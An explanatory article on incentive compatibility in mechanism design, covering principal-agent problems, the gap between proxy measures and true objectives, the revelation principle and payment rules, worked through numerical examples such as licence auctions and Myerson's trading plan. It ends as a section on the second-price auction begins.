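# Incentive compatibility and when a proxy objective serves the principal

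## Principals, agents, and the measures that stand in for what a principal wants

A set of rules, such as an auction, a tax schedule, a bonus plan or a survey, is incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting honestly and acting as the designer intends. The concept is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to construct such rules when participants know things the designer does not and act in their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for founding the field.

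Incentive compatibility concerns how participants behave. A designer must also decide what to reward, and most schemes reward something measurable, such as sales, test scores or bids, instead of what the designer cares about. A scheme can therefore get honest reports and diligent work while rewarding the wrong thing, or it can aim at the right thing but collect unreliable answers.

### Hidden information and hidden action

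In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) describes a relation between two people, an agent and a principal. The agent chooses an action that affects them both, and the principal announces beforehand how the agent's fee will depend on whatever the principal can observe. For example, a shop owner who pays commission is a principal, and the salesman is an agent. Arrow also applies the terms well beyond their ordinary use. He treats a driver as an agent and a person the driver hits as the principal, because the driver's care affects that person's welfare and is hard to observe.

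Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that delegation is a problem only if the agent both wants something different from the principal and knows something the principal does not. An agent who shared the principal's aims would need no inducement, and if the agent had different aims but no private information, the principal would write a contract that spelled out what to do.

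The agent may know a fact that the principal doesn't, such as what a bidder would pay for a painting or what it costs a builder to lay a road. Economists call this fact the agent's type. Arrow calls the situation hidden information, and the older insurance term is adverse selection. If a life insurer charges everyone the same premium, people who expect to die young buy more cover and healthy people buy less. Arrow also describes a factory in a planned economy that conceals how much it could produce, because a planner who knew would set a harder target.

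The agent may also hide what he does, which is called hidden action or moral hazard. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to be careful with the stove, and may even have a reason to burn the house down. Laffont and Martimort find an older case in Adam Smith. Eighteenth-century French landowners supplied their tenants with cattle and took half the crop. They complained that the tenants kept using the animals for carting, which earned profits the tenants didn't have to share, instead of for ploughing. An agent's effort stays hidden only if the result also depends partly on luck. If the harvest depended on labour alone, the landlord could work out the tenant's effort from the size of the crop.

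In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes adverse selection as the problem of getting people to report honestly, and moral hazard as the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires. Many schemes face both. A health insurer, for example, wants to know how ill its customers are and to keep them from choosing the most expensive treatment just because someone else is paying.

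### Messages, mechanisms and equilibrium

A message is anything an agent tells the principal, whether or not it is true. A mechanism is the rule that turns the agents' messages into an outcome and a set of payments. For example, a sealed-bid auction for a painting is a mechanism in which the bids are the messages, the outcome is who gets the painting, and the payment is the amount the winner pays.

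Predicting what agents will do under a mechanism requires a standard for a good choice. The most demanding standard is the dominant strategy, a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina give the two-candidate election as a familiar example in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), a volume of workshop proceedings. A voter can do no better than to vote for the candidate she prefers, however others vote. With a third candidate this no longer holds, because she may do better to vote for her second choice if her favourite has no chance.

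A weaker standard is Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best on average, given what that agent believes about the others and given that they follow their own equilibrium choices. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80, a buyer values it at either 100 or 20, and each thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. Honesty is not an equilibrium under this plan. A seller who values the object at 0 and faces an honest buyer sells at 10 or 50 if he tells the truth, for an average of 30. If he claims 80, he loses the sale half the time and gets 90 the other half, for an average of 45.

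Myerson then alters the plan. Two eager traders (a seller at 0 and a buyer at 100) still trade at 50. When only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price of 20 if the seller is the eager one and 80 if the buyer is. The eager seller now expects 33.3 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie, and honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium. It is still not a dominant strategy, because if the seller knew beforehand that the buyer had reported 100, claiming 80 would bring him 66.7 on average, against 50 for honesty. The plan therefore depends on the two traders speaking to the mediator separately.

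### Honest bids and the wrong winner

V is the value the principal wants, and P is the proxy, the measured quantity that the scheme rewards in its place. A designer has to find out whether agents will behave as the scheme assumes and whether rewarding P also rewards V. Mechanism design deals mainly with agents' behaviour. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes the usual formulation, in which the researcher starts from a given goal, such as a seller's profit or social welfare, and looks for the mechanism that serves it best. A proof that agents will be honest does not show that the goal was the right one.

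Suppose a regulator has one mobile-telephone licence to award. Firm A expects the licence to add 10 to its profits, and firm B expects 7. The public would gain 4 from cheaper or better service if A held the licence and 9 if B did. The regulator runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. This payment rule makes honest bidding each firm's dominant strategy, so A bids 10, B bids 7, and A wins the licence for 7. Both firms behaved as the regulator intended, but the public gains 4 instead of the 9 it would have gained if B had won.

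B is still the better choice if V includes the firms' profits. Profit and the public's gain total 14 under A and 16 under B, and the licence fee only moves money from the winner to the treasury. The one reasonable argument for A is that auction revenue can replace taxes that do economic damage. *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services* (Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues, 2011) presents this argument before concluding that regulators should worry less about revenue. With these figures, if the alternative were to give B the licence free, each unit of revenue would have to prevent about 0.29 units of such damage before A became the better choice.

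Is a reversal like this likely? Cramton and colleagues give a reason to expect it whenever an established firm bids against a newcomer. In their model the incumbent already holds M licences. Each licence earns π(1) if the incumbent stays alone in the market and π(2) if a second firm enters. The newcomer will pay up to π(2). The incumbent compares its profit if it wins, (M + 1)π(1), with its profit if it loses, Mπ(2), and so will pay up to

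(M + 1)π(1) − Mπ(2) = π(2) + (M + 1)[π(1) − π(2)].

The last term is the value of keeping the rival out. Firm A's 10 could arise this way. Suppose A already holds one licence, and each licence earns 8.5 without competition and 7 with it. A earns 17 if it wins and 7 if it loses, so its honest bid is 10, of which 3 is for keeping a competitor out. A really does gain that 3, but largely at the expense of telephone users.

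The model is deliberately simple, and Cramton and colleagues also give the case for the incumbent, which may use new spectrum more cheaply because it already has masts and customers. But Borenstein's *On the Efficiency of Competitive Markets for Operating Licenses* (1988) had already shown more generally that selling licences, or letting holders resell them, does not in general put them to the use with the greatest social benefit, and that the gap between private and social incentives can be quite large. The paper applies the argument to broadcasting licences and airport landing slots.

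Changing who can win, or on what terms, would help. The regulator could reserve the licence for newcomers. If several firms like B competed for it, the price would still be 7, so the treasury would lose nothing and the argument from revenue would no longer apply. Or the regulator could give newcomers a discount on their winning bids. A discount of 25 per cent would let B bid up to 9.33, which is not enough to beat A, but a discount above 30 per cent would let B win. Either remedy requires the regulator to have some idea of V beforehand, and a reserved licence may go to a firm with higher costs and a worse service.

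People can make the same substitution again when they judge the auction afterwards. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, complain that economists call auctions with high bids successes and those with low receipts fiascos. Rules that favour monopoly raise the price of a licence and lower welfare, so a regulator who measured success by revenue would have a reason to restrict competition. Hazlett and Muñoz instead compared 28 national mobile markets by how well they served consumers.

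### The right question and unreliable answers

The reverse failure is just as easy to construct. A town council is considering a bridge that would cost 100, paid for by a national grant. It decides to build if the bridge is worth more than 100 to the residents in total, which is a hard objective to fault, and it asks each resident for a figure. There are ten residents and the bridge is worth 8 to each, so the true total is 80 and the council should not build. But because the residents will pay nothing, a resident who answers 50 takes no risk and may get a free bridge. If the other nine are honest, that answer raises the total to 122 and the council builds.

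Charging residents according to their answers would tempt them to understate the value they place on the project instead of overstating it. The French engineer Jules Dupuit saw this in 1849, in a passage that Laffont and Martimort quote. The ideal toll would charge each traveller in proportion to what the crossing was worth to him, but Dupuit did not believe travellers would admit how much that was.

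Early surveys on the value of environmental goods drew a great many zeros, though many economists had expected enormous numbers. In their Environmental Law Institute paper, Carson, Groves and Machina work out that a very large figure is a respondent's best reply when her own cost is fixed, the good is worth more to her than that cost, and a higher total makes the good more likely to be provided. They explain the zeros by arguing that respondents did not believe the agency would simply add up the answers, and suspected that a high figure might raise their own bill.

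There is better evidence for overstatement where researchers can compare stated payments with actual ones. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 such comparisons from 87 studies of public and private goods. On average, people said they would pay 2.11 times what they paid when the money was real. The median was only 1.41, so a minority of very large gaps accounts for much of the average. The ratio also doesn't isolate strategic overstatement, since some respondents may have answered carelessly because nothing was at stake. An early field test by Bohm (1972), reported in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, points the other way. Bohm tried five ways of asking about a public good, with a real collective decision and real payments where the method called for them, and concluded that the danger of misrepresentation may have been exaggerated.

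So the council cannot assume that its residents are lying, but a free bridge gives them no reason to be accurate, and the council cannot tell a careful 8 from a hopeful 50. A compulsory charge gives residents a reason to be accurate. If the council asks for a yes or no to a bridge that will cost every resident 10, someone who values it at 8 has good reason to say no. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) report that the field generally accepts a single yes-or-no question as incentive compatible when payment is compulsory and the survey has consequences. They also report that such answers carry little information. The council would learn from a no only that the resident values the bridge at less than 10, not that the value is 8.

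### Why a proxy takes the place of value

Principals often cannot observe V directly, so they reward P even though doing so can go badly wrong. A patient cannot tell whether the doctor was as diligent as possible, or how the illness would have gone under another doctor. In the licence case, the bids are known on the day and bind the firms that make them, but the public's gain depends on future prices and coverage.

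Sometimes V is visible but noisy. A landlord can weigh the harvest, but the weather affects it too, and a tenant whose whole income depended on the harvest would carry a risk he may be too poor to bear. V can also become visible too late. It may take ten years to see whether a tenant has kept the soil in good condition, and he needs income in the meantime.

Sometimes the principal and agent both know what happened, but neither can prove it. Laffont and Martimort treat this as a separate information problem called nonverifiability, in which no court can observe what both parties know. A homeowner and a builder may both know that the plastering is shoddy, while the contract depends on an inspector's certificate. In his model of incentive pay, the economist George Baker assumes that value itself cannot be written into the contract.

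Contract terms are costly to use even when a court could check them. Arrow lists the expense of writing a complicated contract, understanding it, and establishing which clause applies, and concludes that there is steady pressure towards simple contracts. Much performance is judged outside any contract, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance, as when professors grade students or superiors assess executives. Medicine is Arrow's most awkward example, because doctor and patient fit the theory of principal and agent almost perfectly, yet he observed that doctors' fees bore no relation to whether the patient got better.

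## Writing down the incentive-compatibility constraints

A scheme's designer has to know whether agents will follow it, whatever it rewards. Hurwicz's 1972 paper gave designers a way to check this. As Ledyard (1989) explains in *Incentive Compatibility*, a mechanism meets Hurwicz's concept if its participants "would not find it advantageous to violate the rules of the process".

An agent can violate the rules by reporting a false type or by acting against instructions, and the designer usually can't detect either. Forbidding violations therefore achieves little, and the designer has to set the rules so that no violation makes the agent better off. Each possible violation gives one inequality, which requires the agent's payoff from complying to be at least as large as her payoff from that violation.

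### Three standards of honesty

In a direct mechanism, each agent reports a type, which may or may not be her true type. Suppose one agent has true type t and reports r, while the other agents have true types s and report m. Her payoff is U(r, m; t, s), where the reports r and m determine the outcome and the true types t and s determine its value to her.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if honesty is best for her whatever the others' types are and whatever they report:

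U(t, m; t, s) ≥ U(r, m; t, s) for all t, r, m and s.

It is ex post incentive compatible if honesty remains best after she learns the others' types, provided they were honest:

U(t, s; t, s) ≥ U(r, s; t, s) for all t, r and s.

It is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is best on average, given her beliefs about s and the others' honesty:

E[U(t, s; t, s) | t] ≥ E[U(r, s; t, s) | t] for all t and r.

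Each condition implies the next. Setting m = s in the first inequality gives the second, and averaging the second over s gives the third.

The implications do not hold in reverse. Suppose two oil firms each survey a tract. To each firm, the tract is worth its own survey figure plus half its rival's. The firm that reports the higher figure wins and pays one and a half times the other's report. If A's figure is 10 and B's is 4, an honest A pays 6 for a tract worth 12 to it. B could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 15 for a tract worth 9 to it. Neither firm would regret its honesty after learning the other's figure, so the rule is ex post incentive compatible. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because if B falsely reports 9, an honest A pays 13.5 for a tract worth 12 and would have done better to report less than 9 and lose.

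When agents have private values, other people's types affect an agent only through what they report, as when a bidder wants a painting for his own wall. The others' true types then drop out of U, so the ex post and dominant-strategy conditions are the same.

Narahari (2012), in *Incentive Compatibility and Revelation Theorem*, gives an example that meets only the Bayesian condition. Two builders compete for a job, and each one's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer asks for their costs, hires the builder who reports the lower one, and pays him (1 + r)/2, where r is his report. A builder with cost t wins with probability 1 − r and so expects

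(1 − r)[(1 + r)/2 − t].

The slope of this expression in r is t − r, so his best report is r = t. But if a builder with a cost of 0.2 knew that his rival had reported 0.8, he would report just under 0.8 and earn about 0.7, instead of the 0.4 he would earn by reporting his true cost.

A designer who uses the Bayesian condition has to know what agents believe about one another. The builder's calculation relied on all costs being equally likely, and with other beliefs he might have misreported. With the ex post condition, the designer doesn't need to know agents' beliefs, because an inequality that holds for every s also holds on average under any beliefs. Bergemann and Morris proved a converse, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises. In a broad class of settings, a designer can achieve an outcome rule under every set of beliefs only if the rule is ex post incentive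 compatible. The result generally fails if the agents' payments must sum to zero.

The buyer can meet the stricter standard without paying more on average. Suppose he pays the winning builder the rival's reported cost instead. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, and since a rival's cost averages (1 + t)/2 when it exceeds t, each builder has the same expected payoff as before. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) describes the general result: when payoffs are linear and each agent's type is a single number, private and independent of the others, every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type the same expected payoff and produces the same expected surplus. But the counterpart may have to allocate by lottery. Outside these conditions, the stricter standard can leave the principal worse off, and the best mechanism in *Allocating Common-Value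 Goods* (2025), where the agents' signals are correlated, relies on the Bayesian condition.

### Obedience and participation

If the scheme also tells agents what to do, the designer needs an obedience constraint. Myerson considers a project that needs 100 in capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time under a diligent manager. A manager who abuses his position gets private benefits worth 30 and cuts the chance of success to a quarter. Investors see only whether the project succeeded, so they pay him w for success and take his collateral A for failure. He obeys if

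½w − ½A ≥ 30 + ¼w − ¾A,

which simplifies to w + A ≥ 120. A manager with no collateral must therefore get 120 for success, or 60 on average. A well-run project earns only 20 on average above its capital, so the investors would lose 40. They can break even only if the manager puts up at least 40 of his own.

The participation constraint is ½w − ½A ≥ 0, which means that the manager expects to be no worse off than if he had refused the job. If the investors could ignore this constraint, they could pay him nothing and threaten him with a punishment he considers as bad as losing 120. He would obey, and they would keep the whole 20. Myerson compares this arrangement to drafting an unwilling manager.

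Participation constraints also differ in when the agent compares joining with staying out. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) requires that no honest bidder ever makes a loss in its dominant-strategy auctions, but only that a bidder who knows her own type doesn't expect a loss in its Bayesian auctions. Under the weaker requirement, some bidders will regret joining, which matters if they can still withdraw.

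When several agents receive instructions, each instruction has to be worth obeying given what the agent can infer from it. Myerson illustrates this in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* with an example based on one of Robert Aumann's. Two players each choose whether to push or yield. If both yield, they get 4 each. If one pushes, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push, they get nothing. A mediator picks at random among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only his own part. A player told to push knows that the other will yield, so he gets 5 by obeying and would get 4 by yielding. A player told to yield thinks it equally likely that the other will yield or push, so he expects 2.5 whether he obeys or not. Both constraints hold, and each player expects 3.33 overall, compared with 3 if they tossed a coin to decide who pushes.

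### The revelation principle

The revelation principle implies that a designer cannot escape these constraints with a more elaborate scheme, such as several rounds of bidding or a bargaining procedure in which everyone exaggerates and the exaggerations cancel out. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honesty and obedience are an equilibrium and each combination of types leads to the same outcome as in the original. Several economists found the principle independently in the 1970s, building on work by Allan Gibbard and Aumann.

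Myerson's proof constructs the direct mechanism. Start with any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, including whatever lies and disobedience that equilibrium involves. A trustworthy mediator then does the following:

1. She asks each agent privately for his type.
2. She works out the message, honest or not, that an agent of that type would have sent in the original equilibrium.
3. She feeds these messages into the original mechanism and sees what it would have told each agent to do.
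4. She works out what each agent would actually have done on receiving that instruction, and privately recommends that action.

If everyone is honest and obedient, the result is the same as in the original mechanism. Suppose an agent of type t reports r instead. The mediator then plays type r's strategy on his behalf. The agent could have played that strategy himself in the original mechanism, and because he was in equilibrium, he would not have gained by it. Disobeying the mediator is likewise equivalent to departing from his own best action in the original mechanism. He therefore has no reason to deceive the mediator, who already plays his best strategy for him.

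Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describe an auction where the highest bidder pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid half of what the object is worth to them. Suppose a mediator instead asks for their true values, halves them and enters the results as bids. The winner then pays the second-highest value, so the new mechanism is the ordinary second-price auction.

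The revelation principle is most useful for showing what a designer cannot do. If no direct mechanism that satisfies the constraints produces a given result, then no equilibrium of any mechanism does. The designer can therefore look for the best scheme among the solutions to a list of inequalities.

### Deriving the best trading plan

In Myerson's trading example from the previous section, the seller values the object at 0 or 80 and the buyer values it at 20 or 100, with each value equally likely. The plan to split the difference failed because a seller who valued the object at 0 did better by claiming to value it at 80. The constraints show how much a mediator has to change that plan.

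Suppose she treats the two sides alike. Two eager traders always trade at 50, and two reluctant ones never trade. When only one is eager, they trade with probability q, at a price that gives the eager one a gain of y. That price is y if the seller is eager and 100 − y if the buyer is. She then has only q and y to choose.

A reluctant buyer values the object at 20 and pays y, so she takes part only if y ≤ 20. A reluctant trader never gains by claiming to be eager, since that leads only to trades at a loss. An eager seller is honest if

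½qy + ½(50) ≥ ½q(100 − y).

The left side is his expected profit from honesty, against a buyer who is equally likely to be reluctant or eager. The right side is his profit from claiming 80, which gets him a sale only if the buyer is eager. Rearranging gives

q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

Splitting the difference corresponds to y = 10 and q = 1, but when y = 10 the constraint limits q to at most 5/8. This limit rises with y, because a better price for admitting eagerness makes lying less tempting. The mediator therefore gets the most trade by setting y at its maximum of 20, which gives q = 25/30 = 5/6. An eager trader then expects ½(5/6)(20) + 25 = 33.33 from honesty and ½(5/6)(80) = 33.33 from lying.

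Myerson compares this plan with two others that also meet the constraints.

| Eager trader's gain (y) | Chance of trade when one is eager (q) | Eager trader expects | Reluctant trader expects | Overall chance of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5/6 | 33.3 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 5/8 | 28.1 | 3.1 | 56% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 25 | 5 | 50% |

Traders who don't yet know their types would choose the first plan, which gives each of them 16.7 on average, compared with 15.6 and 15 under the others. A trader who already knows that he is reluctant would choose the last plan.

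Trade would benefit both sides in 75 per cent of cases, so even the best plan misses one in nine of these opportunities. By the revelation principle, no other way of bargaining can do better. The original split-the-difference plan, for instance, has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims 80, the buyer is honest, and they trade in half of cases. In another, each eager trader claims to be reluctant with probability 0.6, and the two sides trade in only 36 per cent of cases.

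The waste depends on who owns the object at the start. If the person who values it at 20 or 100 were the owner, the mediator could propose a price of 50. The two would trade exactly when the owner's value was 20 and the other's was 80, which is the only case where they should trade.

The best plan makes honesty optimal only on average. The mediator could make it a dominant strategy with the same chances of trade and the same expected payoffs, but she would need a reserve of her own money. She would pay the seller 66.7 when the buyer reported 100 and nothing otherwise, whatever the seller reported, so an eager seller could not increase his receipts by lying. With matching terms for the buyer, the mediator would break even on average, gaining 16.7 when only one trader was eager and losing 33.3 when both were.

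### What the principle leaves open

A mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium may have other equilibria too, as the 5/6 plan does. If the buyer is honest, an eager seller earns the same from lying as from honesty, so he loses nothing by always claiming 80. An eager buyer facing him still does best to be honest, because honesty gains her 20 five times in six and lying gains her nothing. This is a second equilibrium, in which the two trade only 42 per cent of the time.

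In *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, Hammond (1993) complains that people often misread the revelation principle as giving a sufficient condition for a scheme to work, when it gives only a necessary one. Truth-telling is often one of several equilibria, and not always the most plausible. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) had already pointed out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* that the direct mechanism can have bad equilibria unrelated to any in the mechanism it replaces.

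In the trading example, the mediator can remove the second equilibrium by cutting q from 0.83 to 0.8. An eager trader then expects 33 from honesty and 32 from lying, and the advantage of honesty grows if the other trader sometimes lies. The overall chance of trade falls only from 67 to 65 per cent. The problem is harder when agents know about each other. Hammond cites a case from Demski and Sappington in which two agents move together to an untruthful equilibrium that both prefer. Palfrey and Srivastava's *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* shows that with private values a designer can avoid the problem, as long as agents never play weakly dominated strategies (ones that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse).

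Sometimes the designer can remove bad equilibria by changing what happens when reports conflict. In Maskin (2007), *Mechanism Design*, an energy authority wants to choose oil in one state of the world and gas in another. Two consumers, Alice and Bob, know the state, but the authority doesn't. If the authority asks them both and tosses a coin between oil and gas when they disagree, Alice always names the gas state because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always names the oil state because he prefers oil. The authority chooses the right fuel only half the time. Maskin's solution amounts to replacing the coin toss with coal if Alice names the oil state and Bob the gas state, and with nuclear power if Alice names the gas state and Bob the oil state. Given their full rankings of the four fuels, honesty is then the only equilibrium in either state.

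The proof also assumes that the mediator keeps her word. When the seller is reluctant and the buyer eager, the 5/6 plan cancels one sale in six that both of them want. If they could trade anyway, q would in effect be 1, and an eager seller would earn 40 by lying and 35 by honesty, so the plan works only if the cancellation is final. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study designers who cannot bind themselves in this way. They add the constraint that the designer's own later choices must be optimal given what he has learned, which makes the amount he learns part of the design. Arrow's factory concealed its capacity from the planner for this reason. Commitment also needs someone to enforce it. Hurwicz (2007) opened his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, with Juvenal's remark that the guards cannot be trusted either.

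Reporting a complete type may take a lot of effort. An auctioneer who raises the price step by step asks a bidder only whether she is still interested, which the Brown notes suggest bidders may find easier than stating an exact value. With ten licences for sale, a bidder's full type could include a separate value for each of 1,023 possible packages. A mediator also cannot do everything on an agent's behalf. If the original scheme relied on an examination, the mediator can imitate a candidate's application but cannot take the examination for him. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that the principle still applies to costly reports and evidence if the designer uses a more general model that includes hidden actions.

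The truthful version may also require payments that the designer cannot use. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a principal decides whether to approve something after hearing an agent's inflated report. An equivalent truthful scheme exists, but it charges the agent a fee for each approval. A principal who cannot charge that fee has to accept inflated reports if she wants to screen agents at all, though in many cases she loses only the truthfulness of the reports.

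The honesty, obedience and participation constraints contain only the agents' payoffs, so satisfying them doesn't show that the designer has chosen the right goal. His objective, V, enters only when he picks the best of the plans that satisfy the constraints. If he replaces V with P at that point, he gets the plan that maximizes P, and every constraint still holds. This is how the licence auction in the previous section could elicit honest bids and still choose the wrong firm.

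### Checking a scheme for profitable violations

To check a scheme, a designer lists each agent's possible types and everything each type could do instead of complying. She then calculates what that type would gain from each alternative. The scheme fails if any gain is positive, and a constraint is binding if its gain is zero.

Suppose each of a firm's salesmen works in either a rich or a poor territory, and only he knows which. Working hard is as bad for him as losing 10 in pay. In a rich territory he sells 100 units if he works hard and 60 if he idles. In a poor one he sells 60 if he works hard and 20 if he idles. The firm asks him which kind of territory he has. If he says rich, it pays him 30 for selling at least 100 units. If he says poor, it pays him 22 for selling at least 60. Otherwise it pays him nothing.

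| True territory | Report | Action | Payoff | Gain over complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | Works | 20 | – |
| Rich | Rich | Idles | 0 | −20 |
| Rich | Poor | Works | 12 | −8 |
| Rich | Poor | Idles | 22 | +2 |
| Poor | Poor | Works | 12 | – |
| Poor | Poor | Idles | 0 | −12 |
| Poor | Rich | Works | −10 | −22 |
| Poor | Rich | Idles | 0 | −12 |

Either type would get a payoff of 0 by staying out, so both are willing to join. A salesman in a rich territory loses if he lies and works, or if he tells the truth and idles, but he gains 2 if he lies and idles. Economists call this a double deviation, and the firm would miss it if it checked honesty and obedience separately. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (2023) notes a similar one, in which an agent misreports and then decides whether to walk away after seeing the information the mechanism gives him.

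The firm can use the same list to set the payments. Let H be the payment for selling 100 and L the payment for selling 60. A salesman in a poor territory works only if L − 10 ≥ 0. A salesman in a rich territory is honest and works only if H − 10 ≥ L, since he gets L by lying and idling. The cheapest solution is L = 10 and H = 20, where both constraints bind. If the firm had considered only salesmen who lie and then work, it would have required only H ≥ L and paid 10 for either target. Every salesman in a rich territory would then have claimed a poor one and sold 60.

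Larger problems use the same method but need a computer. Without the assumption that the mediator treats both sides alike, Myerson's trading example has eight unknowns, four participation constraints and four honesty constraints, and linear programming solves it. A designer may also tolerate small gains from lying if they think few agents will bother to lie for so little. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) uses such an approximate standard, ε-Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε on average by lying.

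The binding constraints also show what the agents' private information costs the principal. A salesman in a rich territory keeps an information rent of 10 above the cost of his effort. If the firm could tell the territories apart, it would pay 10 for either target. With equal numbers of rich and poor territories, it should therefore pay up to 5 per territory for a survey that identified them.

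## Choosing payments, and the goals no truthful scheme can reach

An allocation rule specifies who gets what for each combination of agents' types. After choosing a rule, the designer still has to find payments that make honest reporting each agent's best choice, and for some rules no such payments exist.

For example, a theatre wants to give its spare seats to people who value them at 5, not 20, because it thinks the first group is poorer. It charges p to anyone who reports 5 and gets a seat, and q to anyone who reports 20 and gets none. Someone who values a seat at 5 will report honestly only if 5 − p ≥ −q, so p can exceed q by at most 5. Someone who values it at 20 will report honestly only if −q ≥ 20 − p, so p must exceed q by at least 20, and no pair of charges meets both conditions.

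### When a type is a single number

Let an agent's type t be her value for an object. If she reports r, she gets the object with probability Q(r) and pays T(r), both averaged over what the others report. Her payoff is tQ(r) − T(r), and U(t) is her payoff from honesty. If type t claims to be type r, she gets U(r) plus an extra (t − r)Q(r), because she values the object by t − r more than type r does. Honesty therefore requires

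U(t) ≥ U(r) + (t − r)Q(r).

Type r must also have no reason to claim to be type t. Combining the two conditions gives

(t − r)Q(r) ≤ U(t) − U(r) ≤ (t − r)Q(t).

The rule must be monotone, meaning that a higher type never has a smaller chance of getting the object. If t is greater than r, then Q(t) must be at least Q(r), and the theatre's rule violates this condition.

The same inequalities determine the payments. As r approaches t, the two outer terms close in on each other, so U rises at the rate Q(t). Adding up these increases from the lowest type, 0, gives

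U(t) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵗ Q(s) ds

T(t) = tQ(t) − ∫₀ᵗ Q(s) ds − U(0).

*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proves that these payments make any monotone rule truthful. An agent of type t who reports r loses the integral of Q(s) − Q(r) from s = r to s = t, which is never negative when Q never decreases. The designer can still choose U(0), the lowest type's payoff, but the participation constraint requires it to be at least zero.

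If an agent gets the object whenever she reports more than some figure c, the formula gives a payment of t − (t − c) = c. A winner therefore pays the lowest report that would still have won. The formula also gives the payment of (1 + r)/2 in the previous section's contract with a builder. Low costs are the favourable types for builders, so the rent adds up from the highest cost downwards.

Monotonicity can stop a principal from pursuing V. Suppose, as in the licence auction, that firms bid more for the power to shut out competitors, and that each extra 1 of profit costs the public 2. The regulator would like a firm's chance of winning to fall as its value rises, but no payments based on the firms' reports can achieve this, so he would need other evidence about competition.

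Because the allocation rule and U(0) determine every payment, they also determine what the principal collects. Myerson calls this the revenue-equivalence theorem. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the winner pays his own bid, each does best to bid half his value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the average price is 1/3. If the winner pays the other's bid, both bid their true values, so the price is the lower value, which also averages 1/3. The theorem assumes risk-neutral bidders with independent values.

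### When a type has several parts

Sometimes a designer cannot rank types from low to high. Suppose a housing office has three flats and one tenant, who is one of three types. The office wants to give flat A to type 1, flat B to type 2 and flat C to type 3. The types value the flats as follows.

| Tenant's type | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
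| 3 | 7 | 12 | 10 |

Prices could separate any two of the types. To separate types 1 and 2, for instance, flat A has to cost between 2 and 3 more than flat B. But with all three types, A must cost at least 2 more than B, B at least 2 more than C, and C at least 2 more than A, which is impossible.

Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that cycles like this are the only obstacle, provided each agent's payoff is her value for what she gets minus what she pays. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. Let b(i, y) be type i's value for y, and let y(i) be what the rule gives type i. Payments can make the rule truthful if and only if, for every cycle of types i₀, i₁, …, iₙ = i₀,

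Σ [b(iₖ₊₁, y(iₖ)) − b(iₖ, y(iₖ))] ≤ 0,

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. Each term is the amount by which the next type values the current type's allocation more than the current type does. In the housing example each term is 2, so the sum is 6.

The condition is necessary because adding the honesty constraints around a cycle cancels all the payments. It is sufficient because the principal can choose payments that give one type a payoff of zero and every other type the largest total of these terms along any chain of types from the first type to it. Going round a cycle never increases a total, so a largest one exists. No type can then gain by claiming to be another, because its payoff from that lie is the total along one of these chains.

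Designers often don't have to check every cycle. Rochet (2024) notes in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* that the condition reduces to ordinary monotonicity when types are single numbers and higher types would always pay more for an extra unit. Michael Saks and Lan Yu showed that checking pairs is enough if there are finitely many outcomes and the set of types is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two types. This result doesn't cover the three tenants, because there are no types between them. In *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021) extend Saks and Yu's result to some sets of types that aren't convex, including buyers who treat goods as substitutes. In *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, Tian and Hu (2024) generalise Rochet's condition to preferences that are not quasi-linear.

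### The second-price auction

If the highest bidder wins, then under the payment formula he pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the second-highest bid. The result is the second-price auction, which Vickrey proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* in 1961, twenty years before Myerson's formula.

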